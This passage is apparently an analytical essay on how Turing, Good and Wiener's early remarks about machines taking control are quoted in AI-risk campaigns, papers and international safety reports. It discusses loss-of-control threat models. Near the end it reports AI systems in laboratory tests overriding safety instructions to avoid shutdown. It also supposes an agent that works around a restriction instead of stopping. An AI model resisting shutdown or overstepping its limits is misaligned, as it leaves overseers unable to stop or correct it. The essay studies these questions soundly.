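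Near the end, Turing turns from the "rational arguments" about thinking machines to the "irrational arguments". He says many people are against the idea "simply because they do not like the idea", and he can see why it is unpleasant. A machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" People would feel humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient. He compares this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity, which no longer troubles anyone because it would take several million years, and says that "this new danger is much closer".

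Turing calls it irrational to refuse to believe in thinking machines because one would dislike them, though a listener could take him to mean that the fear itself was silly. He partly agrees with his opponents that people would be right to dislike such machines. He calls the danger "certainly something which can give us anxiety", acknowledging the feeling without quite sharing it.

| Turing's words in May 1951 | How they read | Why |
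|---|---|---|
| "turning off the power at strategic moments" | Comedy | He describes flicking a switch in the language of a military campaign |
| "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" | Mostly comedy | The injury he names is to human pride |
| "superseded by the pig or the rat" | Comedy | The comparison is absurd, though he calls the possibility "hardly controversial" |
| "this new danger is much closer" | Concern | He drops the comparison and says how the machines differ |
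| "remote but not astronomically remote" | Concern | He corrects an estimate that listeners might take too lightly |
| "I cannot offer any such comfort" | Both | He declines to reassure anyone, having just discussed whether a machine could smoke a pipe |

"If it comes at all," Turing says, the danger will "almost certainly" come "within the next millennium". He has just been talking about millions of years, so he most likely means within a thousand years of 1951. "Almost certainly" applies to the date, and he leaves open whether the danger will come at all. A thousand years is an outer limit, so a takeover in 2030 would fit his words as well as one in 2900. People who think such machines are close and people who think they are centuries away can both quote him, but his words give little support to either view.

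In the '51 Society talk, Turing says that machines would take control but does not call this a danger. He does speak of a danger in the May talk, where he only comes close to saying that machines would take control, with the word "superseded".

Turing recommends no precautions in either talk. The only thing he discourages in the May talk is putting great effort into giving machines a human shape, which he compares to making artificial flowers. He ends that talk by saying that the attempt to build a thinking machine "will help us greatly in finding out how we think ourselves". He probably would not have ended this way if he had wanted the work to stop or even slow down.

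### The case that Turing was mocking the fear

In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that Turing was responding to public alarm with "gentle mockery". Newspapers of the 1940s had told readers that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control", and she thinks present-day alarm about AI repeats the pattern. Her evidence is Turing's references to the pig and the rat, the power switch and *Erewhon*, in which she thinks Butler was ridiculing the opponents of the machine age. She allows that Turing's humour had "a serious edge", and adds that he "seemed almost to welcome" a humiliating lesson for the human race.

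Proudfoot is right about the tone of several lines, but she quotes Turing no more carefully than the campaigners she criticizes. After his remark about the next millennium, she writes "And then, he said" and gives the line about machines taking control. That line comes from a different talk, so a reader would wrongly think that Turing had put a date on the takeover. In her account he jokes that people "might be able to" keep machines subservient, but he said "Even if we could". She also writes that he "ended chillingly" by refusing to offer comfort, although he went on to discuss artificial flowers and the hope of learning how people think.

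*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, goes further, calling Turing "a voice of sanity" and likening Russell, among others, to the targets of his mockery. According to the post, Turing signalled irony by citing *Erewhon* when he made the remark about the pig and the rat. But he made that remark in his May talk and cited *Erewhon* in the other one.

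The same post reports that in 1951 Turing called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote", omitting his qualification "but not astronomically remote". The omission makes the takeover sound further off, whereas Russell's spoken version made it sound nearer.

Turing thought in 1952 that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass his test with no questions barred. Oxford University Press also used this opinion to argue that the time to plan for dangerous AI was far off. That argument is undermined by the fact that machines can now pass the Turing test, which Bernardo Gonçalves (2025) points out in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*.

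Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings, sometimes appears to share this view. In his introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he calls Turing's vision of the future "now hackneyed" and remarks, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." But in the next sentence, which begins with "Nevertheless", he says that the images show Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers in existence were tiny and could manage only the simplest tasks. Quoting him without that sentence leaves out the praise and makes him seem dismissive. Copeland is commenting on how the images look to a modern reader, and does not say whether Turing believed in them.

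### The case that the irony had a purpose

Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks the irony was a method of argument. He compares Turing to David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher, who used irony to get by in a world that found his ideas "both strange and shocking". Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted to unsettle people who were sure of their own superiority, especially intellectuals who were happy for machines to replace other people's work but not theirs. On this reading, Turing was not speaking quite literally, but his humour was not harmless either.

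Turing's earlier writings support this. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he divided the people around a computer into "masters", who plan its work, and "servants", who feed it with cards. He thought the machine would in time take over both jobs. The masters might refuse to let it, he said, and hide their work behind mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He called this reaction "a very real danger", so the danger he had in mind was that experts would hold the machines back. In a 1948 report he wrote that intellectual people were as unwilling as anyone to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, because "they have more to lose". He returned to these people in the '51 Society talk, where he described intellectuals who fear for their jobs.

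There is therefore good evidence that Turing enjoyed teasing intellectuals. Gonçalves goes further, suggesting that Turing had a kind of utopia in mind, in which individuals would bring up their own learning machines and power would spread more evenly through society. Turing does not say this in either of the 1951 talks, and parts of both fit it badly. In the May talk he expects people to feel humbled "as a species", and in the other the machines take control from everybody, not only from the powerful.

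If Turing looked forward to even part of what he described, "warned" means nearly the opposite of what he was doing. Yet even Gonçalves, who reads the passage as satire, uses the word. Writing about machines that replace workers, he says that the turn of intelligence has now come, "as Turing warned".

### The case for taking him at his word

Even if Turing was being ironic, there is no sign that he believed machines would never outdo people. He spent years arguing against that view. His joke about the intellectuals also depends on the prediction that machines will outdo them. If he had thought this impossible, the intellectuals would have been right to feel secure and he would have had no reason to tease them.

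Turing's wording supports the same reading. He uses the phrase "it seems probable" twice in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The first time, he is explaining how a learning machine might choose between conflicting lessons from its past, and he says it seems probable that fairly crude rules would work well enough. He is plainly giving an estimate there, without irony, and he uses the same words a page or so later about machines outstripping people.

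Turing also said similar things where he had less reason to entertain. In a 1948 report for his employer, the National Physical Laboratory, he called it "indisputable" that another species could in theory supersede human beings, and treated intelligent machines as a parallel case. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, said Turing wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) less as philosophy than as "propaganda", to persuade people to take the abilities of computers seriously. Gandy's comment is evidence that Turing was serious, but weaker evidence that his estimates were careful, because propagandists may exaggerate.

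The case that Turing meant what he said is weaker for his sentence about machines taking control, where his argument is thin, than for the one about machines outstripping human abilities. Still, he presented machine control as a conclusion, and he probably did think that machines would end up in charge if people built them and they kept improving. There is much less evidence that the thought distressed him.

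### Which verbs fit

"Predicted" suits Turing's statement that machines would outstrip people, if the writer keeps the condition that somebody builds them. It also suits his sentence about control, as long as "at some stage" is included. "Remarked" is always safe, but it can make a conclusion he argued for, if only briefly, sound like a passing thought.

"Warned" implies that the speaker thinks something bad may happen and wants his hearers to be on their guard. In May, Turing called the machines a "danger" and mentioned anxiety, but he did not ask anyone to act. In the '51 Society talk, which is the one campaigners quote, he mentioned neither danger nor anxiety. That talk can still be read as a warning in the loose sense that he told people to expect something he knew they would not welcome. But this is an interpretation, and a writer who presents it as fact attributes to Turing an attitude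 he did not express. The phrase "this new danger" from May, quoted together with "If it comes at all", would be better evidence of a warning.

Calling the remark a warning also suggests that there were people who could have acted on it. As Copeland notes in his edition of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Sara Turing printed the talk, with some errors, in her scarce 1959 biography of her son. People therefore had somewhat more opportunity to act on it than the history of the typescript suggests.

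Neither talk supports the claim that Turing "viewed the problem as insoluble". In his May talk, he mentioned switching off the power and then moved directly to human pride, without discussing other ways people might stay in charge.

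## Turing and Good in campaign material, 2022–2025

People worried about AI were collecting quotations from Turing and Good to use on politicians and executives more than a year before Russell testified to the Senate. In the spring of 2022, the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* (2022) offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments to convince policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers that AI safety matters.

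### The 2022 competition

Entrants could submit paragraphs of any length, or "one-liners" of 25 words or fewer. They could use other people's words if they cited the source, and the organizers said they might also pay the original author. The judges would reward effectiveness and "epistemic soundness", which roughly means whether an argument holds up. Under the rules, arguments "must not be misleading". After the deadline on 27 May, the organizers planned to test the arguments on each audience.

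Both of Turing's sentences fit the 25-word limit with their qualifiers. His sentence about machines taking control has 24 words, including the reference to *Erewhon*, and his prediction that machines would outstrip people has 21, including "it seems probable". Good's sentence about the last invention has 30 words with the condition that the machine be docile and 14 without it, so quoting it within the limit means dropping or rewriting the condition.

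One entrant wrote that, according to Turing, computers would "at some point" probably exceed the intellectual capacity of their inventors, and then quoted him from "therefore" to "take control". The entrant cited a 2015 *New Yorker* article about Nick Bostrom as a partial source, so the words had probably come second-hand. "Probably" is a fair substitute for Turing's "it seems probable". However, the entrant applied "at some point" to the moment when machines overtake people, while Turing used the similar phrase "At some stage" for when they take control.

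The same entrant added that whether this would be good or bad depends on whether the machines are benevolent. Turing did not say so, but the remark is outside the quotation marks, and he also left open whether the outcome would be good or bad. The entrant used the verb "argued", which is safer than "warned". This was a fairly restrained use of the passage for a contest about danger.

Another entrant offered Good's famous paragraph for policymakers and technology executives. The five-sentence quotation keeps the definition, the docility condition and the two closing remarks about science fiction, which is more than most people who quote Good include. The problem is the accompanying commentary, which says that Good "expressed concern" about controlling the machine and that "History has proven him right".

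"Concern" is a reasonable reading of the docility condition. But nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2022, so neither the intelligence explosion nor the docility condition had been tested. As evidence, the entrant said that more people now took the concern seriously, and quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who recalled that people in the field used to roll their eyes at the idea of AGI. Legg was talking about whether AGI was a respectable subject, which has little to do with whether anyone could control it. A change in opinion might support Good's view that science fiction sometimes deserves attention, but not much else in the paragraph.

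The entrant also supplied a shorter version, which is better because it omits the sentence about history. A separate entry contains the first three sentences of Good's paragraph, including the docility condition, followed by his name and no commentary.

Some entrants appealed openly to expert opinion. One cited the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and applied it to Russell, who was "only 60". Another extended the rule to scientists who call something probable, which Clarke's wording does not cover. Entrants who quote Turing rely on similar reasoning without stating it.

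By contrast, somebody else made Good's argument without mentioning Good. If people can write programs, this entrant reasoned, a program slightly smarter than people should be able to write them too, and could rewrite itself again and again. The entrant hedged the argument with "might" and "could", where Good had written "unquestionably". A policymaker could assess that reasoning without knowing who had worked at Bletchley Park. (Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and a version of Russell's comparison with aliens were also among the entries, so Russell's Senate material was familiar to campaigners before he used it there.)

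One commenter on the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* complained that it rewarded arguments "explicitly optimized to be convincing (rather than true)", and only on one side, but conceded that it was plausibly still worth doing. The rule against misleading arguments partly answers this complaint, as does the checking described in the Center for AI Safety's *$20k in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, which announced the results on 4 August 2022. The Center, an American non-profit, had received over 800 submissions. Twenty-nine volunteers helped choose about the best tenth, which staff then reviewed and fact-checked. However, a fact-checker can confirm that Good wrote the quoted words without checking whether they support the sentence that comes after them.

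It is unclear whether the entries about Turing and Good won anything. The long entry about Good contains Legg's remark, which the Center for AI Safety says came from a winning submission. But the Center's version includes a few of Legg's words that the entry lacks, so it may have come from someone else's submission. The announcement does not show whether the Turing entry or the plain quotation from Good won.

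The Center wanted the winning arguments to serve as points "to riff on in other work". Reusing arguments this way is sensible, but it is risky with quotations, especially if the first person to submit one had not seen the original.

### Long and short versions on campaign sites

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, used a longer quotation from Turing in an October 2024 preview version of its *Quotes* page and had a shorter one on its home page in March 2026.

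| Turing's talk | Competition entry, 2022 | PauseAI's quotes page, 2024 | PauseAI's home page, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for the sake of argument" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| "it seems probable" | "probably" | Kept | Absent |
| "once the machine thinking method had started" | Absent | Kept | Absent |
| "no question of the machines dying" | Absent | Ellipsis | Absent |
| "converse with each other to sharpen their wits" | Absent | Kept | Absent |
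| "At some stage therefore" | Only "therefore" | Kept | Ellipsis |
| "we should have to expect the machines to take control" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon* | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The quotes page has a better text of Turing's passage than the one Russell gave the Senate in writing. It keeps one of the two premises that Russell cut, about machines learning from each other, so readers can see more of what "therefore" refers to. The changes to Turing's text are small: an ellipsis replaces his statement that the machines would not die, a comma is added, and the sentence ends before he mentions Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. The page also has an extract from Butler's 1863 letter about machines gaining ground on people, but it doesn't connect him with Turing.

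Shortened versions of the passage had circulated for at least a decade. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline posted on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the same two sentences as Russell, with an ellipsis in the same place. This doesn't show that Russell copied the timeline, since anyone looking for the two most striking sentences would make the same cut. Muehlhauser also put an ellipsis after "take control", which shows that Turing's sentence continues.

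His heading, which describes a "potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover", is less accurate than his quotation. Turing expected machines to surpass people quickly, but he did not say how quickly they would take over.

Readers can easily find more of the passage. The quotation website Quotewise includes the joke about the intellectuals and the reference to *Erewhon*.

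PauseAI's home page quoted only ten words from Turing, after an ellipsis: "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The words are his and the ellipsis marks the cut, but a visitor could not tell why anyone would expect this, or when. Without the preceding supposition, "should have to" also sounded more like an instruction. The caption called Turing "Inventor of the modern computer", which gave him sole credit for something many people worked on.

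The other quotations on the home page keep their qualifiers. Hinton begins with "If you take the existential risk seriously", and Russell begins with "If we pursue [our current approach]". The physicist Stephen Hawking says that AI "could" end the human race, and Bengio says that rogue AI "may" be dangerous. Only Turing seems to make an unqualified prediction, although in the original he qualified his claim at least as heavily as the others did.

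The cut also weakens PauseAI's own case for stopping people from building the machines, because without the "if" in Turing's argument, the takeover sounds inevitable.

PauseAI's quotes page keeps Good's "unquestionably" and the whole docility condition, but its extract begins with the words "An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". It omits, without marking the omission, Good's definition of such a machine and his reason for the claim, that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A reader may therefore take "ultraintelligent" to mean merely very clever, and it is much less obvious that a very clever machine could improve on its designers' work. PauseAI also quotes Good in support of a pause, although he wanted the machine built early.

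Other campaigners have relied more on living experts or named no expert at all. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* opens with a 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction and names signatories including Bengio, Hinton, and OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. These people can still explain what they meant and change their minds, and several have built the systems in question.

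Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. She opens by attributing the idea of self-improving AI to "scientists" over "many decades". She lists "intelligence explosion" among several terms for machines surpassing human intelligence, but Good used it more narrowly, for what happens after a machine has surpassed everyone. She also writes that scientists have predicted that AI "will eventually" enter a phase of improving itself, though she says in the introduction that crossing the threshold "is not inevitable".

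### Tegmark's radio interview

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The sentence, which PauseAI reproduces, mentions neither Turing nor Good. More than 110,000 people had signed it by March 2026.

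Max Tegmark, the institute's head and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited Turing when he promoted the statement on American radio the following week. According to The World's edited transcript, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he called Turing "the godfather of our field" and said that Turing had spoken in 1951 of what would happen "if we ever build a new species of superintelligent robots". Tegmark had used Good's definition in a 2023 essay for TIME.

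| Turing's talk | Tegmark's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "for the sake of argument" | "if we ever build" | Little: both make the claim conditional |
| "outstrip our feeble powers" | "superintelligent" | A stronger term: Tegmark means computers "vastly smarter than us in every way" |
| "the machines" | "a new species" of "robots" | Tegmark adds both ideas |
| "At some stage" | Absent | The delay before the takeover disappears |
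| "we should have to expect" | "the default outcome" | An expectation becomes something people might avert |
| "take control" | "they are in charge" | Little |

Tegmark was paraphrasing Turing aloud, and the transcript has no quotation marks around Turing's words. His paraphrase is loose, but he does say that the takeover depends on people building the machines, which is an advantage over all three of Russell's Senate texts and both of PauseAI's.

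"Default outcome" is a modern expression for what happens unless somebody prevents it. It is milder than Russell's "insoluble", because a default can be changed, and it is a fair paraphrase of Turing's "should have to expect". But a listener might wrongly think Turing said people could change the outcome.

"Robots" is the least suitable word, because Turing discouraged efforts to make machines look human. "Species" has some basis in his 1948 report but none in the '51 Society talk.

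Tegmark also attributed one of his own premises to Turing. He told the host, Marco Werman, that "intelligence gives power" and that tigers live in zoos because people are smarter than they are, then said that Turing "picked up on this". Turing's paragraph contains no such argument. It comes from Tegmark's comparison with animals, which listeners can judge for themselves. One difference is that people would at least have the chance to decide what kind of machine to build, while tigers had no part in designing people. Tegmark would presumably agree, since he wants people to use that chance to build tools they can control, such as systems that help cure cancer or prevent traffic accidents.

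Right after mentioning Turing, he asked, "why would we do that then, right?" He then demanded that the decision to create a smarter species not rest with "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco", because "everybody needs to have a say". This is close to the statement's condition about public buy-in, which The World left out of the summary in its introduction.

None of this comes from Turing, who saw public opposition as an obstacle and likened it to the religious intolerance of Galileo's time. Tegmark used Turing's conclusion to encourage that kind of opposition.

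When Werman asked whether people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence, Tegmark said "No" and compared the attempt to unplugging a heat-seeking missile in flight. Turing's phrase "Even if we could" had left open whether people could turn such machines off.

Tegmark used human cloning to argue that a prohibition could work. He said that cloning would have been very profitable, but that scientists and the public found it disgusting, feared losing control over their own species and eventually banned it. The example is evidence that people can give up a lucrative technology. How far it applies to AI depends on whether governments could detect a forbidden project and whether rival countries would also hold back, and Turing's remark has no bearing on either question.

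## Wiener's sentence on the purpose put into the machine

Tegmark told Werman that nobody could pull the plug on a superintelligence, meaning that people would have no way to stop it. In 1960 Wiener described a different problem, that people might have a working off switch but learn too late that they should have used it.

### Why criticism may come too late

Wiener starts by attacking the common belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". People who believed this often concluded that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could interfere whenever they liked. He thought learning machines had already proved them wrong.

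Wiener's evidence came from checkers. A simple program gives a fixed weight to each feature of the board, such as the number of pieces or how freely they can move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to favour whatever won. People who played against such programs told Wiener that they showed originality in their tactics and in the weights they arrived at. He concluded that the programs escape "the completely effective control" of the person who made them. The word "completely" matters because the programmer could still switch the computer off but could no longer foresee what it would do.

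Wiener then allows that people may eventually be able to understand every part of any machine, but says this could take them longer than the machine takes to finish its work. Human criticism may therefore be ineffective "until long after it is relevant". He compares this to driving, where the car may already have hit a wall by the time the driver reacts to what he sees.

Wiener's argument does not require a machine cleverer than people. He writes that machines may outperform people at tasks "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". The checkers programs he described were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least", although he thought this level would keep rising and declined to say where it was. Turing and Good reasoned about machines that surpass people, so their arguments apply only once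 such machines exist. Wiener's argument also applies to a fast, stupid machine, so people can apply it to existing software without deciding how close AGI is. Quoting him as an authority on superintelligence extends what he said.

In the most original part of the paper, Wiener explains why an off switch is not enough. He points out that "human action is a feedback action", so people can correct only what they find out about. He compares the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. The operator can stop the machine, but "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

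Wiener illustrates the argument with stories. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener adds that a charm to stop the broom might have been in the master's library, but the boy could have drowned while looking for it. In another story, a bottle factory's owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory fills his warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, and he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

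Wiener's gravest example is a machine that learns when to launch weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win "a nominal victory on points".

The bottle factory helps explain what Wiener meant by "so fast and irrevocable". Six months is not fast, and the owner could have stopped the machines on any day. He didn't because the factory made bottles faster than news reached him that they weren't selling. Wiener presumably meant fast compared with how quickly people learn what the machine is doing. On that reading, the if-clause covers many more machines than a strict reading would, including slow ones that nobody is watching.

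Wiener ends by saying that scientists cannot always justify "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. That passage offers more support for calls for AI companies to slow down than anything Turing or Good wrote about machines taking over.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, using Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. Samuel was well placed to object because he had written a famous checkers program. Russell told the Senate that it was the first successful learning program and had learned to beat its creator. Wiener mentions only IBM's machines, but he very likely meant Samuel's program.

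In the passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, Samuel says that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He thinks that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human beings are as mechanical as machines. (Turing, who had argued on the radio that the brain might be a sort of machine, would not have minded the second option.)

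The website's extract has an ellipsis in the middle of the key sentence. The missing words seem to be "Wiener, to the contrary", which appear in Freethink's sceptical essay about Wiener, *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. They show that Samuel was deliberately reasserting the belief that Wiener had rejected at the start of his paper.

Samuel's reply counters part of what Wiener wrote. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman owners, and said that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". If machines, unlike slaves, have no wishes of their own, the comparison is poor, and so is the idea that machines will come to dominate people because they grow tired of obeying.

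Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's sentence about purpose. The bottle factory has no will either, but it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do, because he gave it the wrong purpose. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also less reassuring than he supposed, because a programmer can approve of a goal without approving of every step a machine might derive from it. Even without a will, machines can also act faster than people can check them.

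Samuel's point that programmers specify a machine's intentions in advance also fits current AI systems poorly. Developers now train these systems by making enormous numbers of small adjustments to them. Russell told senators that large language models "may be forming their own objectives" and that nobody has a way to find out what those objectives are. People still choose the data and the training method, so Samuel's claim remains partly true, but making those choices is very different from writing a system's rules.

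Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* and judged his fears "largely unjustified". By then computers had done a great deal of good, and no machine had brought about the catastrophe Wiener feared. That counts against Wiener's more sweeping remarks about the dominance of the machine, but much less against his conditional advice about machines that people cannot stop in time, since a long run of machines that people could stop does not test it.

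In the same comments, Samuel quotes an earlier paper in which Wiener denied that machines threatened humanity through "an independent will". He thought the danger lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which machines put into material form. Wiener had therefore rejected the idea that machines are genies eight years before Samuel accused him of holding it, and his story of the bottle factory is consistent with that earlier view.

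### Who kept the if-clause

Wiener seems to appear less often than Turing in speeches and campaigns. Neither Russell's Senate texts nor Bengio's testimony mentions him. The people who used his sentence between 2023 and 2025 tended to be writing for other researchers, although a handful of papers cannot show how often people quoted him overall. The sentence may be less common in speeches partly because it is long, and a speaker has to get through the whole if-clause before reaching the advice.

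Russell did use Wiener in a research paper he finished about a month before the July hearing. In a short history of the subject in *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) write that Wiener attributed the risk to the difficulty of ensuring that "the purpose put into the machine" matched actual human preferences. In the same sentence, they mention Turing and credit Good with pointing out the further threat of rapid self-improvement. They quote six of Wiener's words accurately, and "actual human preferences" is a fair modern version of what people "really desire". But they omit his if-clause, which contains everything the sentence says about speed.

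Two literature surveys and a law paper give more of the sentence. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making language models do what people want, quotes all of it and explains it as showing the importance of matching a machine's objectives to people's real goals. This explanation leaves out the condition, though readers can see it in the quotation. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, traces alignment research back to Wiener and changes "cannot efficiently interfere" to "cannot interfere effectively". The change hardly alters his meaning and may even make it clearer, since "efficiently" now suggests saving time or money.

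*Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats Wiener most carefully. It quotes the whole sentence and, unusually, cites Samuel's refutation. It then compares an AI system to a human agent acting for someone else, such as an employee or a lawyer. Economists have long studied what happens when an agent's interests differ from those of the person who hired him, and courts have developed rules for such conflicts. The comparison fits Wiener's if-clause because people hire agents so that they don't have to supervise every step.

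| Wiener, 1960 | Critch and Russell | *Large Language Model Alignment* | *Governing AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" | Absent | Kept, but missing from the gloss | Kept |
| "so fast and irrevocable" | Absent | Kept, but missing from the gloss | Kept |
| "have not the data to intervene" | Absent | Kept, but missing from the gloss | Kept |
| "quite sure" | "ensuring" | Kept | Kept |
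| "the purpose put into the machine" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "which we really desire" | "actual human preferences" | Kept | Kept |

Without the if-clause, Wiener's advice about machines that people cannot interrupt becomes advice about all machines, and is then too strict. Somebody who types the wrong destination into a navigation app can notice the mistake at the next junction and correct it, so they do not need to be "quite sure" before setting off. Most tools similarly let people try something and try again if they dislike the result. Wiener thought fast machines would take away this feedback.

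Wiener made the point unconditionally in an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949. He wrote that machines would do what people ask of them, "not what we ought to ask them to do". The newspaper's editor rejected the draft, but the Freethink essay quotes it at some length, and a writer who wants Wiener's general view of machines and purposes can quote it without cutting the 1960 sentence. The Freethink essay omits the 1960 sentence, concentrates on the passages about slaves and Butler, and concludes that Wiener's "prophecies didn't come true". This omission makes Wiener easier to dismiss, because the 1960 sentence offers advice about purpose, not a prophecy.

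*The history of digital ethics* (2025) credits Wiener with warning of AI before the term existed, citing yet another text, *Cybernetics*, in which he saw a new power "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". "Warned" fits Wiener better than Turing, but in that passage he gives good and evil equal weight.

### The International AI Safety Reports

Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment that about a hundred experts wrote for governments. It names Turing, Good and Wiener as pioneers who "expressed concerns about loss of control", and cites Turing's '51 Society talk, Good's 1965 chapter and Wiener's 1960 paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also names the three and calls them "foundational figures in computing". Neither report quotes them at this point, so neither cuts qualifiers from a quotation, but both merge three different claims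 into one. Wiener certainly expressed such concern. Good's docility condition can reasonably be read as expressing it, and scholars disagree about whether Turing did.

The 2025 report also cites Wiener, along with more recent researchers, for the view that goal misspecification is a main reason AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. Goal misspecification, which Russell calls the King Midas problem, closely matches the second half of Wiener's sentence. Wiener's paper shows that the idea is old, but it cannot be evidence about what causes trouble in today's systems.

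The first half of the sentence gets less attention. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways people can lose control. In "active" cases, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In "passive" cases, people hand over decisions to systems that are "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to hand over more than they would like. Wiener was clearly describing the passive kind, but the rest of the chapter deals mainly with the active kind, which most researchers discuss, and acknowledges that passive loss of control has received "particularly limited study".

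A machine meets Wiener's condition if it finishes before anyone understands what it is doing, even if it does not undermine anyone's control. The experts' agreement in January 2025 that no existing system could undermine human control therefore does not mean that the concern they attribute to Wiener was still some way off.

Whether the owner of Wiener's bottle factory lost control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that standard the owner arguably never lost control, since he could have shut the factory down at any time. The 2025 safety report defines control more broadly, as the ability to oversee a system as well as to adjust or halt it, and he had lost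 oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes even closer to Wiener's example. It argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because AI disrupts things they care about, much as the owner goes bankrupt without the factory gaining anything.

### Which systems people can interrupt now

The full sentence is more useful than the short version for judging existing AI because it covers how people use a system as well as the system's purpose. The same model can meet Wiener's condition in one setting but not in another.

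| System | Can people stop it? | Do they find out in time? | Wiener's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot whose user checks each answer before relying on it | Yes | Usually, if the user can recognize a mistake | Mostly not met |
| An AI agent that asks permission before important steps | Yes | Only if somebody really reads the requests | Met if approval becomes a habit |
| An AI agent that works unattended and can send email or spend money | Yes, but perhaps not before it acts | Often not | Met for actions that nobody can undo |
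| Automated share trading | Yes | Often not, because trades take a fraction of a second | Met for speed, not always for irrevocability |
| A model that anyone can download | Its developer cannot recall the copies | Possibly not | Met for the decision to release it |

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents' failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because people "have fewer chances to intervene", and that one agent's error can spread to others working with it. This reasoning is very close to Wiener's, but it appears in the chapter on reliability, whereas his name appears in the chapter on loss of control. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that AI systems could already send email, post on social media, buy goods and hire people. People can cancel some purchases, but they can't undo the effect of an email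 once someone has read it.

The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 shows why Wiener was right to mention both speed and irrevocability. Critch and Russell describe how trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. People were too slow to prevent the crash, but they were able to reverse the damage afterwards. The programs had different owners, none of whom wanted a crash, so following Wiener's advice to be quite sure of each program's purpose would not necessarily have helped.

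A single AI agent could also meet part of the condition. Suppose a company sends an agent to gather information from websites, and the agent works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company didn't intend this, and nobody is watching the agent.

The company can cut off the agent's internet access as soon as it finds out, but it doesn't get the data in time to stop the agent from acting. Whether the action is also "irrevocable" depends on whether anyone can undo it. The case is also only loosely about purpose. Someone who gives an agent a task usually wants it done within the rules, so an agent that gets around a rule to finish the task has arguably pursued an imitation of what the person wanted. But it might equally have understood the purpose and misjudged what it was allowed to do.

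Some systems may be hard to interrupt for a reason Wiener did not consider. According to the news outlet Rudaw, a United Nations scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs reported that AI systems in laboratory tests had overridden their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow instructions. Wiener described an operator who fails to press the switch in time, but with these systems the switch itself might not work. His advice applies to both cases, since people cannot interfere in either.

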